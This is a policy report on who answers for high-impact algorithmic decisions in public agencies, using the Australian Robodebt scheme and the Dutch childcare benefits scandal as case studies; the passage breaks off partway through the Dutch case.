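# Dividing responsibility for high-impact algorithmic decisions in public agencies

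## The four roles, and how responsibility goes missing between them

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes the state money, whom the police investigate and whom the authorities detain. An algorithm here is any set of rules that a computer follows to turn data into an output, such as a formula that averages a person's income or a model that has learned its own rules from old case files. Decisions made with an algorithm's help are often high-impact, meaning they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person's rights, safety, income or liberty. Some lead to coercive action, which is the use of state power against a person's will, such as an arrest, a detention, a debt demand or the stopping of a benefit.

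Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, notes that algorithms in the public sector more commonly inform a human decision than make it alone. Anyone who investigates a failure therefore has to examine both how the algorithm reached its output and what the official did with it. Agencies have divided the job of controlling these two steps among several people and bodies, with four recurring roles: a governance board, a technical compliance officer, a sign-off panel and an external auditor. This arrangement is meant to let each catch what the others miss, but it also lets each blame the others for a failure.

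### What accountability means

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined it as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

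The process has three stages. In the first, information, an agency might report to a parliamentary committee that it stopped 40,000 benefits last year. In the second, debate, the committee asks why tribunals restored a third of them, and the agency has to answer. In the third, the committee judges the answer, and it may condemn the scheme or press the minister to resign. Bovens insists on this last stage because without the possibility of consequences an actor merely hands over information. The possibility is enough, and the consequence can be bad publicity or a veto rather than a formal penalty. Publishing data or source code does not amount to accountability, since no particular forum has to examine it, and neither does consulting the public beforehand.

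Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, adds two conditions. First, the parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standard. Second, whoever owes the account must be able to give it. An official who is willing to explain a score but cannot find out why the model produced it fails the second condition.

Accountability differs from blame, legal liability and the duties of a job. Blame is a judgement that someone was at fault, but people may owe an account for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without having done wrong themselves. Lechterman reports that some philosophers disagree and treat responsibility as a precondition for accountability. Legal liability is the duty to pay or make good. Strict liability makes people pay for outcomes they could not control, and an agency can settle a lawsuit without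 explaining anything. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses "role responsibility" for the duties that come with a position, such as a laboratory scientist's duty to check the glassware for cracks. A caseworker may have the task of reviewing files even though nobody has the right to question the manager who set the daily quota.

### What each role can know and stop

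The governance board is a committee of senior officials that sets an agency's rules for algorithms and coordinates their use. Its members know what staff show them, which is a business case and perhaps an impact assessment. An impact assessment is a written study, done before a system is used, of what the system is for, how well it works and whom it could harm. Board members seldom see an individual case file. Their power is broad, since a board with real authority can refuse or withdraw a system. They answer to the head of the agency and, through a minister or a budget hearing, to elected politicians.

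The technical compliance officer checks that a system meets the rules. In US federal agencies, most of this work falls to the Chief AI Officer. The officer probably knows more than anyone else in the agency about the system's error rates, test results and training data, though a supplier can limit this knowledge by keeping its method a trade secret. Some officers may be able to block a launch, while others can only write a memo. The officer normally answers to senior managers, who may themselves want the system running.

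A sign-off panel is one or more people who must approve an individual action based on an algorithm's output before the agency takes it. Its members see the person's file but often little about how the algorithm produced the score. They can stop individual actions, but their refusals don't change the system itself. They answer to a line manager and sometimes to a court.

The external auditor may be an ombudsman, a court of audit, an inspector general, a data protection authority or a hired firm. Auditors with legal powers can demand almost any document, but they tend to get involved after the harm has occurred. Many cannot enforce their recommendations and, as Bovens describes it, depend on parliament to press the minister, who in turn presses the head of the agency. Some data protection authorities can issue binding orders, while a hired firm answers chiefly to the client that pays it. Auditors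 also face a dilemma that *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) describes for overseers generally. Much of what they need to know comes from long experience and friendships inside the organisation, but those ties weaken their independence.

The provider, the body that builds or supplies the system, is outside all four roles. It is distinct from the deployer, the body that uses the system. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) report in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that scholars are still asking whether accountability should fall on the official who relied on an output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

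The split comes from the "three lines of defence", a model of internal control common in banks and large companies. The first line is operations, the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks. The second is compliance and risk management, which sets standards and checks that the first line follows them. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two work and reports to the governing body instead of to the managers it inspects. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, issued a widely used statement of the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020, dropping the word "defence".

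In a public agency, the technical compliance officer belongs to the second line, the board sits above all three lines, and the external auditor is outside them. The sign-off panel fits less well because it works as a check, but its members usually sit within operations, under the same manager and targets as everyone else there. The model also depends on each line doing its own checking. If caseworkers trust compliance to have tested the software, compliance trusts caseworkers to catch the software's errors, and audit samples only the paperwork, then nobody has checked the software even though all three lines exist.

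### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility to any one official when many contribute to a government decision in many ways. The usual solutions assign responsibility to whoever is at the top, or to everyone together. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by whether the official's act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether the official acted free of ignorance and compulsion.

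The 2017 essay examines the excuses that officials offer under these tests. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would also clear every possible substitute, leaving no one responsible. Ignorance excuses only those who had no duty to know. To be responsible, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, not the particular mistake. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually had choices, but unpleasant ones.

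This approach pursues individuals further than most inquiries do, but Thompson concedes that it has a limit, because the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' wrongdoing. His remedy is to name overseers in advance, whose job is to watch the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, the public knows whom to blame. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands", though hands with more precisely defined responsibilities. Boards and compliance officers for algorithms are extra hands of this kind, but they most often lack precisely defined responsibilities.

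A forum can hold the organisation itself to account. Courts often do this because it spares them from working out which official did what. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a good reason for it: organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to grant it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. But fining an agency spends public money and may have no effect on the people who made those choices.

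### The responsibility gap and its critics

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines raise a deeper problem. In his view, we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. But a learning machine changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that has adapted to the building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The operator did not choose this behaviour and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, so nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such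 machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

He also considered the remedy that agencies now favour, a human expert who verifies each output. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and he dismissed the remedy because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. That is too quick for fraud scores, since an agency may want software to choose which files its experts read. But the economic pressure he identified is real, because every minute of careful review reduces the saving that justified the purchase.

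Critics have disputed the premise about control. Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argued that the idea of a gap rests on false assumptions about how technology develops and what responsibility is. People can build practices that hold humans responsible for machines, as they have done with strict liability. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he chose to drive knowing the risk. On this view, there is no responsibility gap when harm is foreseeable, though the chapter allows that one may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

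The debate is still open. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the gap cannot be resolved, with "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to absorb the uncertainty. For public agencies, the deflationists have the better case. An agency that buys a fraud model knows that the model will flag some honest people, even if the agency cannot know which. Many harmful systems do not use machine learning. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, relied on averaging incomes. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) attributes the problem to delegation in general. In its main example, managers press a poorly trained personnel officer to rank job applicants with software unsuited to the post. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation from the officer, who gives a bad one in good faith, but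 the applicant has no right to question the officer's boss or the developer. Better organisation could fix every part of this. A responsibility gap, in the wider sense that fits such cases, is any harm for which no person or body can fairly or effectively be made to answer.

### The moral crumple zone

Someone may still be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

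One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not clear the operators of blame, since their actions did make things worse, but she argues that the coverage overlooked the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the regulators who let them.

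A sign-off panel can easily end up in the same position as the operators. Michael Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible outcome when the real choices are made earlier, in deciding what the system optimises and which data it uses. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) likewise finds that a nominal human supervisor does not close responsibility gaps when AI is used in disaster response.

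### One stopped benefit, five gaps

An invented case shows how all four roles can be filled and still fail. A national agency that pays housing benefit buys a model that gives each recipient a fraud score from 0 to 100. Everyone who scores above 80 is referred to a reviewer, who can stop the payment. The supplier trained the model on past investigations, in which wages that varied from month to month had often been a sign of hidden earnings. A hospital cleaner who works variable shifts scores 87, although she has declared every hour she worked. The reviewer approves stopping her payment, she falls two months behind on the rent, and her landlord evicts her.

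Her case contains five kinds of responsibility gap, which this report sorts by where the arrangement of roles broke down. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, two philosophers of technology, instead sorted gaps in 2021 by the type of responsibility that is missing, such as culpability or public accountability.

**Knowledge.** The responsible person was not told what they needed to know. The board approved the purchase after reading that the model found fraud three times as often as random checks, but none of the papers it received gave the number of honest people flagged. The board could have stopped the system, but nothing it had been given was a reason to. Its members are not excused, because they could have asked for that number.

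**Power.** In the spring the compliance officer had tested the model and found that seven in ten of the flagged people with irregular wages had done nothing wrong, but the officer could not suspend the system. The officer reported to the programme director, who had a savings target and filed the memo. Thompson writes that in organisations generally, those who know of a defect may lack the power to fix it, and those with the power may not know of it, "though usually they should have known".

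The approver gave the cleaner's file little attention, although it contained payslips that matched her declarations. The approver had 120 files to clear that day, at four minutes each, and the screen showed the score in red. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which experiments have found in human reviewers. The number of files also mattered. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), which concerns large deployments of AI agents, argues that once decisions arrive faster than people can verify them, nobody both authorises and understands them, and better tools only shift the point at which this happens. The organisation then has to slow the decisions down, assign ownership of them in bulk, or let the system act and accept the liability. The cleaner's agency did none of these and continued to require the approver's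 signature.

**Scope.** The rules did not cover the system. The agency required an impact assessment for every "automated decision", but because a human approved each stop, its lawyers classed the score as advice and nobody wrote an assessment. This differs from a waiver, which is a formal decision that a safeguard need not apply to a particular system, and from a risk acceptance, which is a named official's signed decision to use a system despite its known risks. Both of those record who made the decision, while a gap in scope leaves no record for an auditor to find. Whether a human gives final approval is also a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* points out that a risk score that assists a criminal court may deserve more scrutiny than a fully automatic translation of company news.

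**Consequences.** No one can be made to pay compensation or repair the harm. Fourteen months later, an ombudsman finds that the agency was wrong to stop the benefit and recommends repayment, compensation and a new test of the model. The agency repays the benefit but declines to pay compensation or retest the model, and the ombudsman has no power to order either. The supplier's contract excludes liability for decisions made by staff. The programme director has moved to another ministry. The cleaner has lost her flat, and the agency disciplines only the reviewer.

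## Robodebt: an unlawful debt scheme that passed every check

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded that people repay welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme ran from 2015 until late 2019 and raised 794,000 unlawful debts against 526,000 people, according to Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). Carney is a law professor who ruled against the debts when he sat on the tribunal that heard some of the cases. The scheme used a simple formula and no machine learning. Government lawyers, two departments, a cabinet committee, an ombudsman and a tribunal all had some chance to stop it, but none did.

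### How the scheme created debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services set the policy and looked after the legislation. Recipients had to declare what they earned in each fortnight, because earnings in a fortnight reduced the benefit for that fortnight. The scheme checked these declarations against tax records, using a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the process in steps:

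1. The software took the person's income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-declared.
5. If the person failed to show this, the department demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have removed.

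The software divided a person's yearly income, Y, by 26 and subtracted r, the amount they had declared for a fortnight. If Y/26 − r was positive, it treated the difference as undeclared earnings. This works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Anyone whose income varies earns less than the average in some fortnights, so they will seem to have undeclared earnings in those fortnights even if they declared every dollar correctly. People are also most likely to need a benefit in those fortnights.

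Take an invented shop assistant who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
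| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | $50 |

The software calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. To prove this, she needs payslips or bank statements, possibly from years earlier, because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year. Carney identifies two legal errors besides the averaging itself: the scheme made people disprove a debt that the government should have had to prove, and it treated an average as evidence about particular fortnights, which it cannot be. The departments already held data showing that recipients' incomes were often unstable.

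Human Services had used averaging before, but only as a last resort after staff had investigated a case. Staff raised about 20,000 debts a year this way, while Robodebt raised 20,000 a week. The main change was that the department withdrew the investigators. In the terms used earlier, it abolished the sign-off panel and left each alleged debtor to do the panel's work.

### The legal advice and the cabinet

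In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that calculating benefits from averaged income might not be consistent with social security law. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared the concern but felt pressed for time.

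In February 2015, Human Services sent a minute about the proposal to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up after a change of government, found that Human Services had recognised in the minute that averaging would require new legislation and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. The minute also linked averaging to 866,857 planned reviews and savings of about $1 billion. Morrison authorised Human Services to develop the proposal with Social Services.

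Social Services now had the legal warning and a say in the proposal. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, got past the warning by rewording the proposal and telling two Social Services officials that it would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew throughout that automatic averaging would be central. The plan could not work without it. According to figures in Information Age, the plan required about 867,000 interventions over three years, or 289,000 a year, but Human Services had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year.

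Deception only partly explains why the warning disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Ryman and a colleague honestly saw no difference in principle between averaging as a last resort and averaging by default. By late March, the two officials whom Withnell had misled also came to believe that the scheme needed no new law. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, still thought that it involved no averaging. The department had thus dropped its objection for two incompatible reasons (some officials thought that averaging was lawful, and Wilson thought that there would be none), and nobody had written down a reason that a lawyer could have tested.

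On March 25, 2015, the Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that decides on spending, approved the scheme. The committee was the closest thing Robodebt had to a governance board. The proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 from the social services portfolio. For six to eight weeks before the budget, ministers met for four to six hours at a time and worked from summaries by the Department of Finance, paying little attention to the attached proposals.

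The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison's part. The Royal Commission found that he had seen the February warning and had done nothing to make sure the departments prepared the legislation. It raised the possibility that he had dishonestly avoided asking an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him, reasoning that a minister with that much work had to rely on the signatures of department heads, and that a question from him would not have helped. The head of Social Services would presumably have asked Wilson, and Wilson would have asked one of the officials who had changed their minds and been told that the scheme complied with the law.

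That is a fair defence against an accusation of dishonesty, but it also means that the committee could not detect an error by the departments, because it had no other source of information. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that the result gives ministers plausible deniability, since they can reply, "I was not advised". Thompson's test, which depends on whether an official had a duty to know, is stricter than the test for corruption. A minister who read in February that the law had to change had good reason to ask in March why the change was no longer needed.

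The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to his workplace. The compliance branch at Human Services was profoundly ignorant of social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers, and a senior executive pressed staff to meet an unrealistic timetable. The commission concluded that, with competent independent legal advice, the committee would very likely have approved the scheme only with new legislation, if at all.

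### The Ombudsman's investigation

By the end of 2016, people who had received false debts were complaining publicly. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, answered on national television, "We will find you, we will track you down." In January 2017, Human Services paused the scheme to fix operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation on his own initiative.

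The Ombudsman asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department's reply of February 23 left out the 2014 advice. After a second request, the department sent the advice on March 1 with three false claims: that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging, that Social Services had therefore stopped believing new legislation was necessary, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman on each of these points and by leaving the advice out of the first reply. She could have answered honestly that Human Services had promised her not to use averaging and had broken the promise.

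According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with law and policy. The Royal Commission thought the report had avoided the legal question. It found that the report "gave the scheme a veneer of legitimacy" through silence and lack of clarity, as quoted in the Canberra Times. It also criticised the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, for not commissioning or recommending outside legal advice.

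The Ombudsman relied on Social Services for its files and could not tell which ones were missing. One determined official can deceive an auditor in that position. But the most important question, whether the scheme was lawful, did not depend on those files. The Ombudsman knew that the scheme averaged income, and an independent lawyer could have compared that method with the Social Security Act. By March 1, the office also had an official legal opinion pointing to the problem. Carney notes that the Royal Commission found a culture of "keeping in with government" at the office, which left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about legality out of its reports. An external auditor that relies on the audited body for facts therefore needs its own means of testing them, and must be willing to use those means when the body offers a reassuring explanation.

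The favourable report did more harm than no report would have, because it gave the government something to cite in the scheme's defence. Human Services resumed and expanded the scheme. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two programmes that followed. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the problems were public.

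In 2017, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) also had a chance to examine the scheme when Human Services hired it to help with operational problems. The department paid the full contract price but never received the final report, which the Royal Commission found was substantially complete. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to deliver the report so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by Campbell, and none of the documents that PwC produced recorded such an instruction. Whatever the reason, the department was able to pay for an outside review and let it lapse without anyone outside noticing.

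Campbell's successor, Renee Leon, raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in 2018, but the scheme continued for another year. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had dishonestly overstated the arguments for the scheme, though the corruption investigation later cleared her.

### The tribunal and the courts

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal was the only body that repeatedly looked at the debts themselves. It could reconsider a decision from scratch, and from early 2017 some of its members ruled that averaging could not support a debt. Each ruling cancelled the applicant's debt but did not bind the department in other cases.

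Human Services could have appealed against these rulings to the tribunal's second tier, where hearings were public. Carney says it did not appeal because it wanted to keep its defeats from becoming known. Meanwhile, it went on sending the same demands to other people. People had to ask for an internal review before they could go to the tribunal, and only about 400 of the 794,000 faulty debts, or one in 2,000, ever reached an outside reviewer. The department did not label Robodebt cases, so officials later had to count them by going through debt files by hand.

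In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. That November, in a case brought by one debtor, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court held that her debt was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages and, in 2020, announced refunds. The legal question was not difficult, but five years of internal review had failed to settle it, and it took a court to do so. Carney points out that comparable accountability systems have failed abroad, including in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

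### Findings, penalties and compensation

The Royal Commission delivered its report in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Withnell, Wilson, Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. Information Age reported 16 referrals to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards of conduct.

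The anti-corruption body at first refused to investigate. After public complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the refusal. A deputy commissioner then heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days. Her report, published on March 11, 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

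Neither of the two will face prosecution. To find corruption, the deputy commissioner had to be reasonably satisfied on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The most damaging evidence was also unusable in court. Anti-corruption bodies can override the privilege against self-incrimination, but prosecutors cannot then use the testimony, as Monash Lens explains. Withnell admitted during the investigation that he had written the changes that made it look as if there would be no averaging, and that he had always known there would be. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that without such admissions a jury could have reasonable doubt about his state of mind, and it reached a similar conclusion about Wilson.

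In Bovens's terms, the rule on evidence helped investigators obtain an explanation but prevented the most serious consequence. Both officials had already retired. Felicity de Somerville, who had $11,500 taken from her bank account by the government without warning in 2017, told Michael West Media that the decision was "grossly disappointing" (*'Grossly disappointing'*, 2026). Most of what went wrong was not legally corruption. The deputy commissioner agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but classed the failings as serious maladministration, for which her legislation provides no penalty.

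The public paid for the refunds and compensation. According to Carney, the government had to refund or cancel debts worth $1.751 billion. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that $721 million was wrongly taken from around 400,000 people. The refunds only returned people's own money, and compensation came from a class action. Its first settlement, in 2021, was $112 million, and the second, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026, added $475 million. Including costs, the second settlement comes to $548.5 million, and the total for refunds, cancelled debts and settlements is about $2.4 billion. Money cannot reverse some of the harm, as Canberra Daily links the scheme to a number of suicides.

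### What is in force at the end of 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automation. First, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in its services. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Second, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

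The government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. At the end of 2026, Australia still has neither the framework nor the monitoring body. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. On September 7, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill to create mandatory rules, including human oversight and the power to override high-risk decisions.

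Chaney's main example was aged care. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes an automated tool that determined older people's support packages for most of a year, while staff could not override results they thought were wrong. The government eventually offered a remedy, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect". So three years after the Royal Commission, a department could still introduce an automated system that no one had the power to correct.

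Other reforms have gone further. Budget proposals must now state whether they need new legislation, include any legal advice on that question and say whether the government's solicitor agrees with the advice. This rule would have put the 2014 advice before the cabinet committee if officials had described the scheme honestly. A 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman with investigations and widens the Ombudsman's access to agency records. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its cases, and can refer those problems to the Administrative Review Council, a revived advisory body. An agency that receives a referral from the tribunal has three months to report what it has done.

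From December 10, 2026, the Privacy Act also requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. Carney notes that organisations must disclose that they use a program, but not how it works. Shop assistants with false debts would therefore learn that a computer was involved, but not that it had divided their income by 26.

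The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates government technology, requires agencies to appoint officials accountable for implementing the federal AI policy. A 2025 revision of the policy also provides for a named owner of each AI use within its scope. This improves on Robodebt, where responsibility was spread over two departments and several layers of management. But an official who is accountable for an agency's compliance with the policy does not necessarily approve particular systems or have the power to suspend them. The policy also requires agencies to publish statements on their use of AI, and Carney cites a February 2026 evaluation that found patchy compliance.

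A more basic limit is that the policy applies only to AI. Carney uses an Australian Senate committee's definition of AI, which covers systems that produce outputs "without explicit programming". A formula that programmers wrote out in full doesn't meet that definition, so the policy probably would not have covered Robodebt. The US federal memorandum on AI also excludes rule-based systems. The legal framework for automated decisions, which is missing, would close this gap in scope.

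### Carney's structural argument

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own, because it considered the reforms to budget proposals and Ombudsman investigations enough to prevent a repeat of Withnell's and Wilson's conduct. Carney asks more broadly whether the reformed system would stop a future scheme that had every feature of Robodebt except its illegality, so that no court could end it on a point of law.

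Carney doubts that it would. People might not discover how the scheme worked, because the government has kept the rule that exempts cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. He credits the new tribunal with offering people who complain a better hearing than before. But if only one faulty decision in 2,000 reaches an outside reviewer, while a computer issues 20,000 debts a week, the harm will grow much faster than the tribunal can find it. Even when the tribunal finds a systemic problem, the law only requires the agency to report on its response, which doesn't guarantee that it will fix anything.

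Carney thinks the reforms hardly touch the causes of these weaknesses. Governments automate welfare largely to save money, so ministers and officials have an interest in defending the savings. Recipients have little power, and many cannot afford to lose a payment while they argue about it. A public service that is eager to please ministers will not reliably correct itself. He also doubts that governments would use safeguards such as pilots and consultation with the people affected before launching a large savings measure, since they are unlikely to announce one in advance. He instead favours continuing outside oversight, such as regular performance audits, and possibly a new regulator.

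Experience since Robodebt only partly supports his view. In 2024, the old tribunal ruled that officials had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights. The bureaucracy suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, which it had not done for Robodebt. The new tribunal then referred the issue to the Administrative Review Council as its first systemic problem, but the council declined to inquire.

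In a second, more worrying case, an automated system cancelled unemployment payments from April 2022 in ways that did not match the law, and the tribunal never detected it. The department responsible was late to pause the cancellations. In August 2025, the Ombudsman found that the department's policy staff and lawyers had failed to coordinate and that its quality checks had missed the error. Carney recognises many of the failings that the Royal Commission found in Robodebt, although here no one needed to mislead an auditor for the system to keep running.

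## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the audits that followed

Carney asked whether anyone would stop a scheme that had every feature of Robodebt except its illegality, and the Dutch case gives a partial answer. The Dutch tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often for whole years, because of small errors or missing documents. An Australian court ended Robodebt, but the highest Dutch administrative court ruled for years that the law required these demands.

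### How the tax authority pursued parents

Childcare benefit refunds part of what working parents pay for childcare, and the poorest parents can get back more than 90 per cent. The benefits department of the tax authority paid it in monthly advances, based on parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settled the final amount after the year ended. Parents got the money quickly, but an error could go unnoticed for months.

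From 2013, the department used a risk classification model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International described the model in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. The model was trained on past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Each month it scored new and amended claims between 0 and 1, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The reviewers did not see why a claim had scored highly. They asked the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and could stop the benefit in the meantime.

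A 2020 investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that nationality entered this process in three ways. First, the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. The department argued that it needed this information because entitlement depended on lawful residence, but it could have checked residence status directly. Second, the department still held records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018, years after it should have deleted them. Third, staff used nationality in searches for organised fraud. For example, after reports about some Ghanaian nationals, they requested a list of all applicants with that nationality.

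The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, the tax authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of fraud. When the team suspected an agency, officials often stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it and left each family to prove its innocence. This did not require an algorithm, so removing the model would not have protected these families.

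The all-or-nothing rule made both routes so destructive. The law granted the benefit for childcare that parents paid for, and the tax authority took this to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit. Under a second provision, parents owed any sum to be recovered "in full", which officials and judges read as leaving no room for leniency.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800, and she owes the other €1,200. She passes the whole benefit on to the childminder but can prove only €800 of her own share. A proportional rule would recognise costs of €11,600 and a benefit of €10,440, so she would have to repay €360. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,800, thirty times as much, even if she had only lost a receipt.

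Several years of such demands could add up to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused ordinary payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. They often applied this label because the debt was large, even though the all-or-nothing rule had made it so.

### How the inquiries divided responsibility

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report of December 17, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised all three branches of government.

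Parliament had passed the strict law without a general hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when they produced unreasonable results. It had also pressed ministers to take tougher action against fraud. Members of parliament could have changed the law at any time, but they had little information about how it affected families. The committee criticised the cabinet for giving parliament late and incomplete answers, partly because ministers withheld internal documents. Parliament therefore helped cause the harm, although it was also supposed to hold ministers to account.

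The minister of social affairs was responsible for the childcare law, and the finance ministry for carrying it out. Each could treat the harshness as partly the other's responsibility, much as the two departments did in Australia.

Some officials knew something was wrong. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits department, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the parents of one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. This is an example of the gap in power described earlier, because Palmen understood the problem but could only write a memo. In December 2024, she became the state secretary responsible for compensating parents.

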